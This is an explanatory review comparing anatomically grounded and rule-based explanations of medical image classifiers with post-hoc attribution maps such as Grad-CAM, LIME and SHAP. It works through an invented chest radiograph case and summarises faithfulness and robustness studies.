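# Rule-based and anatomically grounded explanations for medical AI compared with post-hoc attribution

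## What counts as an explanation of a medical AI prediction?

Rule-based and anatomically grounded explanations account for a medical AI system's predictions in terms clinicians already use, such as the heart, the retinal vessels or the ratio between two widths. Post-hoc attribution, the more common alternative, scores each pixel, patch or automatically found segment of an image for its influence on the prediction. The scores are usually shown as a coloured heatmap over the image. All of these methods belong to explainable AI, which exists because a deep neural network turns an image into a diagnosis through millions of small calculations that nobody can follow.

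One reason to want an explanation is that a model can reach the right answer on the wrong evidence. The review *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026) reports that some models that detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, rely on the chest drain that doctors insert to treat it. These models fail when the drain is absent, as it is in patients who have not yet been diagnosed. Opinion is divided on whether explanations should be compulsory. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, Innani, You and colleagues (2026) cite a panel of 37 experts, convened by the European cancer society ESMO, that ranked performance and generalizability as essential for AI-based biomarkers but explainability as only recommended. They think explanations matter most early in adoption and in high-stakes decisions.

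### An enlarged heart, with a probability of 0.86

Take an invented case, whose numbers serve only as illustration. A hospital sends a chest radiograph to an image classifier, a neural network that developers have trained on thousands of radiographs with known findings. For each finding the network computes a single number, the logit, which can take any value, positive or negative. The sigmoid function converts the logit *z* into a probability between 0 and 1:

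*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

For "enlarged heart" the logit is 1.8, which gives a probability of 0.86. Explanation methods often work with the logit because the probability changes little when it is close to 0 or 1. A fall in the logit from 5 to 4 lowers the probability only from 0.99 to 0.98, while an equal fall from 0.5 to −0.5 lowers it from 0.62 to 0.38. Both numbers show how strongly the model favours the label, but neither measures reliability, because models sometimes assign high probabilities to wrong answers.

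Radiologists have a much older way to judge heart size, the cardiothoracic ratio, which Danzer described in 1919. It is the greatest width of the heart's shadow divided by the greatest inner width of the chest. The standard measurement uses a posterior-anterior (PA) film, for which the patient stands and the X-rays pass from back to front. In the invented case the heart is 14.0 cm wide and the chest 27.5 cm, so the ratio is 14.0 / 27.5 = 0.51. This is just above the usual threshold of 0.50, so the film counts as showing an enlarged heart. If the heart were 2.5 mm narrower, the ratio would be exactly 0.50.

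The ratio is a rough guide even when measured perfectly. Radiopaedia's *Cardiothoracic ratio* entry calls it a coarse marker of disease and notes that a fat pad beside the heart, or a film taken while the patient breathes out, can raise the ratio when the heart is not enlarged. Another criterion uses the heart's width alone. *Novel Indexes in the Assessment of Cardiac Enlargement Using Chest Radiography* gives its cut-offs as 155 mm for men and 145 mm for women. The 140 mm heart in the invented case is normal by that criterion, so two accepted clinical rules disagree about the same film.

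Software takes these widths from a segmentation mask, which labels each pixel with the structure it belongs to. *RadAgents* (2025), a system of AI agents for reading chest radiographs, finds the row of pixels where the heart mask is widest, then divides the distance between the leftmost and rightmost heart pixels by the distance between the leftmost and rightmost lung pixels on the same row. Danzer's version instead adds the greatest distances from the midline to the left and right heart borders, which may lie at different heights, and divides the sum by the greatest width of the chest, wherever that is. Measuring on a single row can therefore make both widths smaller and shift the ratio either way, which could decide the label for a film at 0.51. The automatic measurement still works well across many patients. In *AnyCXR* (2025), ratios from automatic masks separated normal from enlarged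 hearts with an area under the curve of 0.93, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

The usual measure of a mask's quality is the Dice score, twice the overlap of two masks divided by the sum of their sizes:

Dice = 2 |A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

The Dice score measures the overlap between two masks, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical masks. If a program marks 40,000 pixels as heart, a radiologist marks 44,000, and they share 39,000, the score is 2 × 39,000 / (40,000 + 44,000) = 0.93. What the score means depends on where the second mask came from. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) reports a Dice score of 0.995 for hearts on 200 radiographs, but it compares its own masks with published masks from the same segmentation model. The score therefore shows that the model gives repeatable results, not that it agrees with a radiologist.

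The explanation beside the 0.86 could be a heatmap with a warm patch over the left border of the heart, or a sentence about an anatomical unit ("hiding the heart lowers the logit more than hiding any other structure") or a measurement ("the cardiothoracic ratio is 0.51, above the threshold of 0.50"). With the heatmap, the clinician has to guess whether the heart's width, its shape, or perhaps a pacemaker lying over it mattered. The sentence about hiding the heart names the structure but leaves the clinician with the same guess. The ratio is the most specific explanation and the easiest to check, since anyone can measure it with a ruler. But that sentence doesn't show that the network used the ratio, and the network may have reached its logit of 1.8 some other way.

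### Faithful, plausible and understandable

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it accurately describes what the model's output depends on, and plausible to the extent that it agrees with what a clinician expects to see. A clinician can judge plausibility by looking at the explanation, but testing faithfulness requires a comparison with the model, for instance by altering the region the explanation highlights and recording whether the output changes.

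*Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from staff of the US Food and Drug Administration, gives an example of an explanation that is faithful but not plausible. A flawed classifier uses patient information in the background of the image to separate sick patients from healthy ones, and the explanation highlights that information. No radiologist would accept the highlighted information as evidence of disease, but the explanation accurately shows what the classifier relies on, which anyone deciding whether to buy the software would want to know.

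An explanation can also be plausible but unfaithful. Suppose a developer trains a second network on explanations written by radiologists and uses it to write a sentence for each prediction. For the invented film, it produces "the heart is wide relative to the chest". The sentence is plausible and happens to be true of the patient, but the second network learned to imitate radiologists and did not have to track what the classifier computed. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper on language processing, discusses such generators and warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. One practical reason, according to *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, is that nobody can tell it from a faithful one by inspecting it.

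Other authors use different terms for much the same division. Lago and colleagues write "fidelity" for faithfulness. Innani and colleagues separate "causal validity" (whether altering the highlighted region changes the prediction) from "causability" (whether the explanation gives a pathologist a clinically meaningful understanding). They hold that clinical trust requires both.

Understandability is how readily and correctly a practitioner can interpret an explanation, and it varies separately from the other two. A clinician might take the blue areas of a heatmap to mean "healthy" when they mean "little influence on the prediction", even if the map is faithful. Only studies with practitioners can measure this. In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) asked 39 nurses and physicians whether they understood each explanation and, separately,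 whether it improved their understanding of the model. Formal assessment of any of these qualities used to be rare. Of 490 radiology studies of deep learning published between January 2016 and January 2021, 179 included some form of explanation and only one formally measured its quality.

### Where the features come from, and when the explanation is made

Surveys usually sort explanation methods by how and when they produce an explanation. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Biomedical Image Analysis* (Dagnaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists the common divisions: built into the model or computed after training ("post-hoc"), for one image or for the model as a whole, and tied to one type of model or usable on any. These divisions leave out where the features come from, which is the main difference between a heatmap and a statement about the heart. Combining the source of the features with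 the timing of the explanation gives four kinds of explanation, shown here for the invented radiograph.

| | Features found automatically | Features defined in advance |
|---|---|---|
| **Computed after training** | A heatmap over the film | "Hiding the heart lowers the logit most" |
| **Built into the model** | "This patch resembles one that the model learned from enlarged hearts" | A model that measures the ratio and classifies on that alone |

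*Interpretable Fundus Image Classification via Ring-Based Retinal Vasculature Features* (2026) describes a classifier that uses measurements of the blood vessels in ring-shaped zones of a fundus photograph, a picture of the back of the eye. Its features were fixed beforehand, and its explanation is part of the calculation that produces its prediction. For one healthy eye, the researchers compared this explanation with an attribution map for RETFound, a large general-purpose retinal model. Both models classified the eye correctly, but the attribution map gave positive scores to broad areas away from the vessels. The map may still be right, because it explains a different model, and RETFound may well depend on those areas, as the researchers suggest.

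*PiPViT* (2025), another retinal classifier, also has a built-in explanation, but it learns its features during training. These features are prototypes, characteristic image patches that the model compares with each new image. For a sample with diabetic macular oedema, a swelling of the central retina, the first three prototypes corresponded to a swollen retina, changes in the pigment layer and fluid within the retina. People recognised these signs in the prototypes afterwards, without having specified them in advance. An earlier model of the same type performed worse, and its prototypes did not match the known signs of disease.

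Hiding a predefined region, such as the heart, and observing how the output changes is a post-hoc method, even though the region is anatomical. In *Segment Anything in Pathology Images with Natural Language* (2025), the researchers first trained an ordinary cancer classifier on tissue slides. They then outlined tissue structures with a separate segmentation model, without using the classifier, and altered these structures. They counted as important those whose alteration raised the classifier's error most. LIME, a widely used attribution method, also hides parts of an image and records the output, but it uses an algorithm to divide the image into "superpixels", patches of similar pixels. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) points out that such patches may not correspond to anything a person would find meaningful.

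An explanation can be both anatomical and post-hoc, so the usual opposition between the two is misleading. Anatomical explanations differ from attribution maps in where their features come from. In *Efficient KernelSHAP Explanations for Patch-based 3D Medical Image Segmentation*, Brioso, Sichili and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the features. They applied one post-hoc method to one network, which outlines lymph nodes and the spleen on CT scans, and changed only the features: whole organs, regular blocks, or regular blocks cut along organ borders. Whole organs gave about nine features per explanation, and the blocks typically gave several hundred. The regular blocks often scored better on tests of faithfulness, while the organ-based features were easier to interpret clinically.

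### Three meanings of "rule-based"

In radiology software, "rule-based" usually refers to clinical criteria. *CXReasonAgent* (Lee, Yoon and Choi, 2026) connects a language model to measuring tools for 12 diagnostic tasks on chest radiographs. The language model never receives the image. A tool measures the cardiothoracic ratio by fixed geometric steps, applies the clinical criterion and returns both, and the user can ask to see the measuring lines on the film. On one film the tool measured 0.42, a normal ratio. MedGemma, a medical model that works directly from the image, estimated about 0.6 and concluded that the heart was enlarged. Both systems gave a ratio and a conclusion, but the user could check only the tool's measurement.

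*CARE-X* (2026) describes a similar chain, from heart width to chest width to ratio to threshold, with a higher threshold of 0.55 for films taken from front to back. In both systems the rule produces the diagnosis, so stating the rule is a faithful explanation. If a developer attaches the same sentence to the separate network that produced the 0.86, it is no longer guaranteed to be faithful. Unless qualified, "rule-based explanation" means an explanation stated in measurements or criteria from medical practice.

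Machine-learning researchers often use the phrase for if-then conditions that an algorithm finds after training. The best-known method is Anchors, which *Nothing Else Matters* (2016) introduced. An anchor is a set of conditions on the input under which the model's prediction rarely changes, whatever happens to the other features. Its precision is the share of altered inputs meeting those conditions that keep the original prediction, and the algorithm looks for the shortest set of conditions with high precision. Brown and colleagues show an anchor for a model that predicts deterioration on hospital wards. If lactate is above 1.4, respiratory rate above 20, heart rate above 92 and delivered oxygen above 21, each at a stated hour, the patient's predicted risk will probably stay in the top 5%. The algorithm chose these thresholds because they keep this model's prediction stable, so they need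 not appear in any guideline, even though they look like clinical cut-offs. Anchors for different cases can also contradict each other. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) tested anchors on income, reoffending and loan data and found conflicts in every dataset.

A classifier can also consist of rules. *Lightweight structure-aware explanations for rule-based models* (Umbrico, Bologna and colleagues, 2026) examines 207 rules, averaging 3.5 conditions each, that predict arm swelling after radiotherapy for breast cancer. An algorithm extracted the rules from an ensemble of 30 neural networks. Each prediction can be traced to explicit conditions, but many rules may apply to one patient, and the same variable may recur in several of them. In a user study, participants found the raw rules less interpretable and less useful than a version that ranked the variables and grouped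 them into clinical factors.

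## How do post-hoc attribution maps work, and how reliable are they on medical images?

A developer needs only the trained network and the invented film to make a heatmap. Medical researchers most often use Grad-CAM, LIME or SHAP, according to *MRxaI* (Blake, Chockler and colleagues, 2023), a comparison of such methods on brain scans. Grad-CAM uses values from inside the network, LIME needs only the network's output, and SHAP has versions of both kinds.

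### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) works on convolutional networks, which detect patterns in an image layer by layer. Each layer produces a set of feature maps, and each map is a coarse grid with high values where the network has detected a particular pattern. DenseNet-121, the convolutional network in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, turns a radiograph of 320 × 320 pixels into 1,024 final feature maps of 10 × 10 cells each.

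Grad-CAM first computes the gradient for every cell, which is the rate at which the logit *z* changes as the value in that cell rises. It averages these gradients over each feature map *k* to get one weight per map:

*α*ₖ = (1 / *HW*) Σ ∂*z* / ∂*A*ₖ(*u*, *v*)

Here *A*ₖ(*u*, *v*) is the value in row *u* and column *v*, and the sum runs over all *H* × *W* cells. Grad-CAM then adds up the weighted maps cell by cell and replaces negative totals with zero:

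*L*(*u*, *v*) = max(0, Σₖ *α*ₖ *A*ₖ(*u*, *v*))

Suppose there are only two feature maps, with weights of 0.5 and −0.3. If the cell over the left heart border holds the values 4 and 2, its score is 0.5 × 4 − 0.3 × 2 = 1.4. A cell with the values 1 and 3 scores −0.4, which Grad-CAM sets to zero. A reader therefore cannot tell a cell that counts against an enlarged heart from one that has no influence.

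Many convolutional networks, including DenseNet-121, average each feature map and pass the averages to a single linear layer. For these networks, the cell totals, before Grad-CAM removes the negative ones, add up exactly to the logit minus a constant that the linear layer adds. If that constant is −0.7 in the invented case, the 100 cells add up to 1.8 + 0.7 = 2.5. The map shows which parts of the film contributed to the logit, but it is not an independent check on the prediction.

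The map is also coarse. If the invented film is 35 cm wide, each of the ten columns covers 3.5 cm. The heart exceeds the cutoff for enlargement by only 2.5 mm, a fourteenth of a cell's width. Software enlarges the grid to fit the film and smooths it, which makes the map look more precise than it is. Blake and colleagues mention a network for three-dimensional brain MRI scans whose last layer had only 3 × 3 × 3 cells, too few for the enlarged map to be clinically useful.

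### LIME and SHAP

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) makes many copies of the film, hides a random selection of superpixels in each, and records the network's outputs. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* used 1,000 copies per explanation, with the hidden superpixels set to zero. LIME then fits a linear model to the results:

*g*(*s*) = *w*₀ + *w*₁*s*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*s*ₙ

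Each *s* is 1 if the superpixel is visible in a copy and 0 if it is hidden, and copies that resemble the original film count for more in the fit. The fitted weight *w* is the superpixel's score. If the superpixel over the left heart border has a weight of 0.6, showing it raises the logit by about 0.6 in copies close to the original. The linear model assumes that the effects of superpixels add up. This assumption fails for a network that needs both heart borders to estimate the heart's width, because hiding either border removes the evidence.

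SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) scores each part of an image by its Shapley value, which is its average contribution to the network's output over all orders in which the parts could be added to a reference image. If the network gives a film a logit of 1.8 and a blank reference image a logit of −1.2, the scores add up to the difference, 3.0.

Kernel SHAP, the segment-level version, hides and shows superpixels much as LIME does. Exact values for single pixels are impractical to compute because the number of combinations doubles with every pixel, so pixel-level versions rely on gradients. One of them, expected gradients, blends the radiograph with a randomly chosen reference radiograph and computes the gradient at each pixel of the blend. It multiplies each gradient by the difference between the two radiographs at that pixel, then averages the results over many blends. *Can saliency maps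 flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* used 100 samples per explanation and 50 reference radiographs.

All three methods assign scores to locations in the image. A network that computed the cardiothoracic ratio exactly would depend on both heart borders and both inner chest walls. A perfect attribution map would mark those four places but would not show that the network had divided one width by another. A network that had learned to recognise a rounded left heart border, or a particular density behind the heart, could produce a similar map.

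### Maps compared with radiologists

The obvious way to test a heatmap is to compare it with a radiologist's outline of the finding. In the best-known comparison of this kind, published in 2022, Saporta and colleagues tested seven attribution methods on CheXpert, a collection of chest radiographs from Stanford Hospital. One group of radiologists outlined the findings, and a separate group located the same findings to set a human standard. The maps did worse than the clinicians. *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform*, Harvard Medical School's official account of the study, expressed doubt that the maps were ready for "prime time".

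*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* used the same benchmark in 2026 and added a vision transformer, a newer type of network that cuts the image into patches and combines information across them. A map scored a hit if its highest point fell inside the radiologists' outline. Across 520 findings, Grad-CAM's hit rate was 0.575 for DenseNet-121 and 0.381 for the transformer, ViT-B/16. Radiologists who marked the most representative point of each finding reached 0.888.

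The hit rate depended heavily on the finding and the hospital. DenseNet-121 reached 0.964 for enlarged hearts at the hospital that supplied its training data, but only 0.053 for pleural thickening (a thickened lung lining) on films from Vietnam. A Grad-CAM map for the invented film would therefore very probably peak on the heart. Because the heart is a large target near the middle of the film, that would be weak evidence that the network had measured it.

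When a map misses the expert's outline, the reason is also hard to determine. The method may have put the evidence in the wrong place, or the network may really depend on something outside the outline, in which case the map is faithful but implausible. *Balancing misclassification errors in image-based inference using problem domain semantics* (2025) compared five training runs of each of three models on CheXpert images. The runs differed only in their random starting weights, but the overlap between the maps and the experts' outlines varied substantially, so a localisation score from a single run is only a rough estimate.

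### A test with a known answer

In *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (2022), Jin, Li and Hamarneh built a model whose evidence they knew, so that a miss would not be ambiguous. They generated synthetic MRI scans of brain tumours, round for low-grade tumours and irregular for high-grade ones. Each case had four MRI sequences, separate images that bring out different tissue properties. The tumour's shape matched the label in every case on the contrast-enhanced sequence (T1C), but in only 70% of cases on another sequence (FLAIR).

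After training, they tested the network on scans in which only one of these two sequences showed the correct shape. It was right 99% of the time when that sequence was T1C and never when it was FLAIR, so it relied entirely on T1C. A faithful map should therefore have put its scores on the tumour in the T1C image. Jin and colleagues measured the share that landed there for 16 attribution methods:

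| Method | Share of the map's scores on the tumour |
|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 0.49 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.42 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.22 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.08 |
| LIME | 0.05 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.02 |

The test is strict, since a network may judge an outline partly from the pixels just outside it, but that hardly explains a share of 0.02, or even 0.22. Grad-CAM also produces only one map for all four sequences in scans of this kind, so it cannot show which of them mattered. Most of the other methods identified the important sequences but located the tumour poorly.

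Jin and colleagues also trained a network on real scans and asked six neurosurgeons to rate how closely its heatmaps matched their own judgement. SmoothGrad, which had scored 0.03 in the synthetic test, received the highest average rating, 0.7 out of 1. The ratings are not very reliable, because agreement among the neurosurgeons was low, at 0.16 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The neurosurgeons also tended to assume that a heatmap faithfully showed how the model had decided, and accepted or rejected the model's suggestion according to how plausible the map looked.

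Even two tests of faithfulness can disagree. In a deletion test, researchers remove the parts of an image in order of their scores and track how quickly the model's performance falls. A steep fall suggests that the explanation identified the parts the model needs. LIME ranked first of the 16 methods in a deletion test on the real scans but 13th in the test on the synthetic ones. The two tests used different networks, which may explain part of the gap.

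### Different methods, different maps

If several methods explain the same prediction, their maps should overlap. In 2022, Rafferty, Nenutil and Rajan tested this in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Breast Tumour Classification*, using a network that classified mammograms as benign or malignant. They compared LIME, SHAP and RISE. RISE hides random parts of the image thousands of times and averages the masks, giving more weight to those under which the network's confidence stayed high. For each of 56 test images, they took the six superpixels that LIME ranked highest, counted the pixels in them, and selected the same number of top pixels from the SHAP and RISE maps.

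| Maps compared | Average share of pixels in common |
|---|---|
| LIME and RISE | 28% |
| LIME and SHAP | 25% |
| RISE and SHAP | 22% |
| All three | 9% |

Some of this disagreement arises because LIME and SHAP give one score to a whole superpixel while RISE scores single pixels, and because the three scores measure different things. Still, a clinician who sees only one map cannot tell that another standard method would have marked mostly different tissue.

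On some mammograms with irregular breast shapes, all three methods marked the black background. Rafferty and colleagues blamed the methods, because the network classified 96% of the test images correctly. They list this inference as an assumption, and it is doubtful because an accurate network can still rely on the background, particularly when its images come from two different collections, as these did.

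Two radiologists then scored the maps for ten mammograms from 0 (completely different from expert opinion) to 3 (complete agreement). No map received a 3. The first radiologist's scores totalled 11 out of 30 for RISE, 6 for SHAP and 4 for LIME. The second's totalled 4, 7 and 4, so the two disagreed on which method was best. Blake and colleagues found a third ranking on 1,252 brain MRI slices with visible tumours. The average Dice score, which measures overlap with a radiologist's outline, was 0.33 for Grad-CAM, 0.27 for SHAP, 0.16 for LIME and 0.10 for RISE. The team ran nearly everything on default settings, as a hospital without specialists probably would.

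Methods also disagree on newer networks. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* measured how strongly each map concentrates on the chest. For DenseNet-121, Grad-CAM and SHAP gave similar results (correlations of 0.66 to 0.79), while LIME agreed only weakly with either. For a transformer, LIME and SHAP agreed fairly well (0.51 to 0.62), but Grad-CAM agreed little with either (0.08 to 0.22). The transformer's Grad-CAM maps were spread almost evenly over the film, so the researchers preferred LIME and SHAP for that network.

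### Sanity checks

A map might also depend on the image alone. An algorithm that traced the edges in a radiograph would outline the heart whatever the network had learned. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues proposed checking for this by replacing the network's trained weights with random numbers and making the map again. If the map looks the same, it cannot be explaining what the network learned. According to a summary in *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* (Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), several widely used methods produced similar maps with trained and random weights.

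*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* reports that Grad-CAM passed a check of whether its maps change when a model's learned weights are randomised. With only the final classification layer randomised, the average correlation between the old and new maps was 0.03 for DenseNet-121 and −0.13 for the transformer. Passing shows only that the maps depend on the learned weights. Despite passing, the transformer's maps had a hit rate of 0.381.

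Guided backpropagation scored highest on the synthetic tumour test, at 0.49, but Kowsar and colleagues cite earlier evidence that its maps can fail to reflect what the network has learned. A method that mainly traces edges could do well on a synthetic tumour with a conspicuous outline, so its top score may be weak evidence that its maps are faithful.

### Transformers and degraded images

Kowsar and colleagues tested 11 attribution methods on ResNet-50 (a convolutional network), ViT-Base (a vision transformer) and CLIP (a transformer that learned to match images with captions). They used everyday photographs and ten medical datasets, including CT, retinal scans, microscopy, skin photographs and breast ultrasound. They ranked the methods on six measures of faithfulness, localisation and stability, then averaged the ranks.

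The ranking of attribution methods depends on the network. Plain gradients score each pixel by how much a small change in it would alter the output, and SmoothGrad averages these gradients over 25 noisy copies of the image. Occlusion slides a small square across the image and records the change in the output.

| Method | Rank on ResNet-50 | Rank on ViT-Base | Rank on CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 1 | 11 | 7 |
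| Plain gradients | 2 | 7 | 6 |
| Occlusion | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM | 4 | 1 | 2 |

Some methods barely work as intended on the newer networks. On the everyday photographs, guided backpropagation and plain gradients have insertion and deletion scores that are identical to three decimals for both transformers. Guided backpropagation changes how gradients pass through ReLU units, which standard vision transformers do not use, so it probably changed almost nothing.

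The exact ranks are less reliable than the general finding that they shift. In the supplementary tables of *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, the two localisation measures have identical values throughout the ResNet-50 results, so the average rank counts one result twice. On two of the medical datasets, ResNet-50 put virtually every test image in the same class, and all 11 methods scored 0.500 for localisation there. The benchmark does not include chest radiographs and covers only images that the network classified correctly.

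Grad-CAM ranked first on ViT-Base but did poorly on chest films with ViT-B/16, in studies that used different tests and different networks. Kowsar and colleagues mostly measured how the output changes when pixels are removed or restored, while the chest study compared the map with anatomy. For the medical datasets, the "ViT-Base" results come from MedViT, a transformer designed for medical images. A developer cannot assume that Grad-CAM will suit one transformer because it suited another.

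Stability is a separate problem. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues compared maps for clean images with maps for the same images after lower contrast, JPEG compression or speckle noise. They tested ten methods on eight networks, half of them transformers. JPEG compression and speckle noise also lowered the networks' accuracy, so some of the maps changed because the predictions did. Lower contrast is a cleaner test because it barely changed accuracy on skin images.

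Repetto and colleagues used several measures of similarity. One compares the visual structure of two maps and gives identical maps a score of 1. After the loss of contrast, Grad-CAM's maps scored 0.92 on this measure for ResNet-50 but 0.60 for ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional network. SmoothGrad's maps scored 0.62 for ResNet-50 and 0.82 for ConvNeXt. A second measure smooths both maps first, which reduces the effect of small shifts. The study also compared two transformer-specific methods, AttnLRP and LibraGrad, at lower contrast. For three of the four transformers, the more stable method under one of these measures was the less stable under the other.

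Repetto and colleagues conclude that SmoothGrad is the most robust method for convolutional networks, but in the benchmark by Kowsar and colleagues it was the least stable of the 11 methods on everyday photographs with ResNet-50. The studies differ in their images, disturbances and measures, and stability under one set of conditions evidently does not carry over to another. A hospital that changes its image compression could therefore see its heatmaps change, and would have to test its own network to find out.

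### The case for heatmaps

Despite these results, attribution maps have practical advantages. They need no annotated images or segmentation masks, so a developer can apply them to an existing classifier for any finding, including those with no clear anatomical location. Grad-CAM is also fast. In tests by Jin and colleagues on three-dimensional brain scans, it took 0.6 seconds per explanation, compared with nearly six minutes for LIME and more than half an hour for a method that samples Shapley values. With DenseNet-121, a single run of the network produces the maps for all 14 findings.

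Attribution maps also do better in some comparisons with radiologists. In *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods*, Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues (2021) tracked the eyes of five radiologists reading chest radiographs. Grad-CAM maps matched the radiologists' gaze about as well as the radiologists matched one another, but only on one measure. The result is also limited because radiologists look at areas that turn out to be normal.

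The strongest argument for heatmaps is that they can point to evidence that nobody thought to list. Blake and colleagues mention brain-scan explanations that highlighted the eyeballs, perhaps because their sharp edges resemble those of a tumour. Suppose the network behind the 0.86 had learned that films with a certain text marker in the corner usually come from sicker patients. This pattern would be a shortcut, meaning that it predicts the label in the training data but is not evidence of disease. A heatmap could highlight the marker, whereas an explanation that scores only the heart, the lungs and the ribs would leave it out. This works only for shortcuts that have a specific location. If the network relied on the overall brightness of one hospital's films, the evidence would be spread across the whole image, and the heatmap would not direct the reader to any particular region.

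## How is the importance of an anatomical region measured?

To score the heart in the invented film, software hides the heart, reruns the classifier and records how far the logit falls. Most anatomically grounded explanations build on this step. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, 2020) sorts 26 explanation methods by how they remove a feature, which model behaviour they explain, and how they summarise each feature's influence. They include LIME and SHAP, which can score a heart as easily as a superpixel.

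The full procedure has six steps:

1. A segmentation model labels each pixel with the structure it belongs to.
2. The researcher groups the labels into anatomical units, such as "heart" or "both lungs".
3. Software removes one or several units by putting a replacement value in their place.
4. The classifier, with its weights unchanged, processes the altered image.
5. Software records how much the output has changed.
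6. For a global result, the researcher repeats this for many patients and averages the changes.

Measuring importance by deletion works better on whole regions than on single pixels. A convolutional network pools information from neighbouring pixels, so deleting one pixel of the heart usually leaves the output unchanged, even if deleting the whole heart would change it greatly. Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)*, use this observation to argue for scoring groups of pixels. Innani and colleagues recommend features with a biological meaning, such as cells, glands or tissue regions. Errors in the region masks and the choice of value that replaces the deleted pixels can distort every score.

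Averaging the changes across patients can also hide a region's importance. Suppose that removing the heart lowers the logit by 1.2 for a patient with an enlarged heart and raises it by 1.2 for a healthy patient. The average change is 0, although the heart affects the logit in both cases. Researchers can avoid this by averaging the absolute changes or by reporting sick and healthy patients separately.

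### Removing one region at a time

The simplest score compares the complete image with the image that lacks one unit:

*r*ᵢ = *v*(all units) − *v*(all units except *i*)

Here the value function *v* gives the model's output, in this case the logit, when only the listed units are present and the replacement value fills the rest.

The invented film has three regions: the heart (H), the lungs (L) and everything else (E), which includes the ribs, the spine and any text marker. The model's logit for the complete film is 1.8.

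| Unit removed | Logit of what remains | Single-removal score |
|---|---|---|
| Heart | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Lungs | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Everything else | 1.4 | 0.4 |

Removing the heart lowers the probability of "enlarged heart" from 0.86 to 0.65. The probability stays above one half because the lungs and the rest of the film also raise it. The explanation takes four runs of the network, one on the complete film and one with each unit removed.

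### Brain areas, retinal vessels and tumour tissue

In *Visualizing Convolutional Networks for MRI-based Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease*, Rieke, Eitel and colleagues (2018) measured the importance of named brain areas by covering one area at a time and recording the change in a network's predicted probability. They had trained the network to tell MRI scans of people with Alzheimer's disease from scans of healthy older people, using a dataset of 969 scans of 344 people, and it reached 77% accuracy. They had warped every scan onto a standard brain, so one atlas of named areas fitted them all and no scan needed its own segmentation.

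For patients with Alzheimer's disease, the middle temporal area received 29.7% of the total relevance and the inferior temporal area 14.8%. Both lie in the temporal lobe, where the disease starts. The hippocampus, a memory structure that the disease affects early, received only 4.1%. Differences in size probably explain part of the gap. The percentages are sums of heatmap values within each area, so if every voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) is given its area's score, a large area has a higher total than a small one with the same effect on the prediction.

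Rieke and colleagues also point out that covering one area at a time leaves the others visible, which is a weakness when a network draws on slight changes across the whole cortex. For the same network and patients, the gradient method assigned only 6.1% of the importance to the middle temporal area and spread the rest widely. They recommend gradient methods where the evidence is likely to be spread out.

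Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Multi-Task Retinal Imaging Reveals Microvascular Signals for Systemic Risk Stratification*, tested whether the vessels of the retina carry information about other organs. They trained networks on fundus photographs from a collection of 11,011 images of 2,719 people with type 2 diabetes to predict poor blood-sugar control, kidney abnormality, and abnormalities in two or more organ systems. They then masked the vessels, the macula (the area of sharpest vision), the optic disc (where the nerve leaves the eye) or the background, and measured each region's importance by the fall in the area under the curve (AUC).

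For kidney abnormality, masking the vessels lowered the AUC from 0.665 to 0.610, the largest fall for any structure, while masking the optic disc made little difference. This evidence is weak, partly because the 0.665 matches none of the three networks' test AUCs for this task (0.503, 0.609 and 0.629) and Wang and colleagues give no confidence interval for the fall. If they used the 655 test images with a kidney label, of which 22% were abnormal, the margin of error on a single AUC would be roughly ±0.05, about as large as the fall. Comparing the same images before and after masking reduces that uncertainty, but having several images per patient increases it. For abnormalities in several organ systems, the test AUCs ran from 0.462 to 0.505, which is about chance level, so masking could not show which structures mattered.

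The optic disc result also conflicts with a heatmap. Grad-CAM highlighted the disc in correctly classified kidney cases for ResNet-50, the network that Wang and colleagues chose for their main analysis. If the masking test used the same network, the heatmap may have been wrong, or the network may use the disc but rely on other evidence when the disc is masked. Removing only the disc gives a score near zero in both cases.

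A fall in AUC also measures something different from a fall in the logit, because the AUC depends only on how well the model ranks sick patients above healthy ones. If masking the vessels lowered every patient's logit by 1.2, every prediction would change but the AUC would stay the same. A change in AUC therefore shows whether a structure helps the model separate sick patients from healthy ones, but it cannot explain the prediction for an individual patient.

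In *Segment Anything in Pathology Images with Natural Language*, Chen, Hou and colleagues measured the importance of each kind of tissue structure by blurring it and dividing the classifier's error after blurring by the error before. Their segmentation model, PathSegmentor, outlines whatever structure a user describes in words. The classifier distinguishes two types of breast cancer, invasive ductal and invasive lobular carcinoma. The data were 985 slides, 787 ductal and 198 lobular, and the classifier reached an AUC of 0.936. In their example, blurring the tumour tissue raised the error from 0.003 to 0.012, an importance of 4.

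That ratio makes the effect look larger than it is. The error is the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct label. If both figures come from one slide, that probability fell only from 99.7% to 98.8%. When a model is almost certain, tiny changes in probability produce large ratios between losses.

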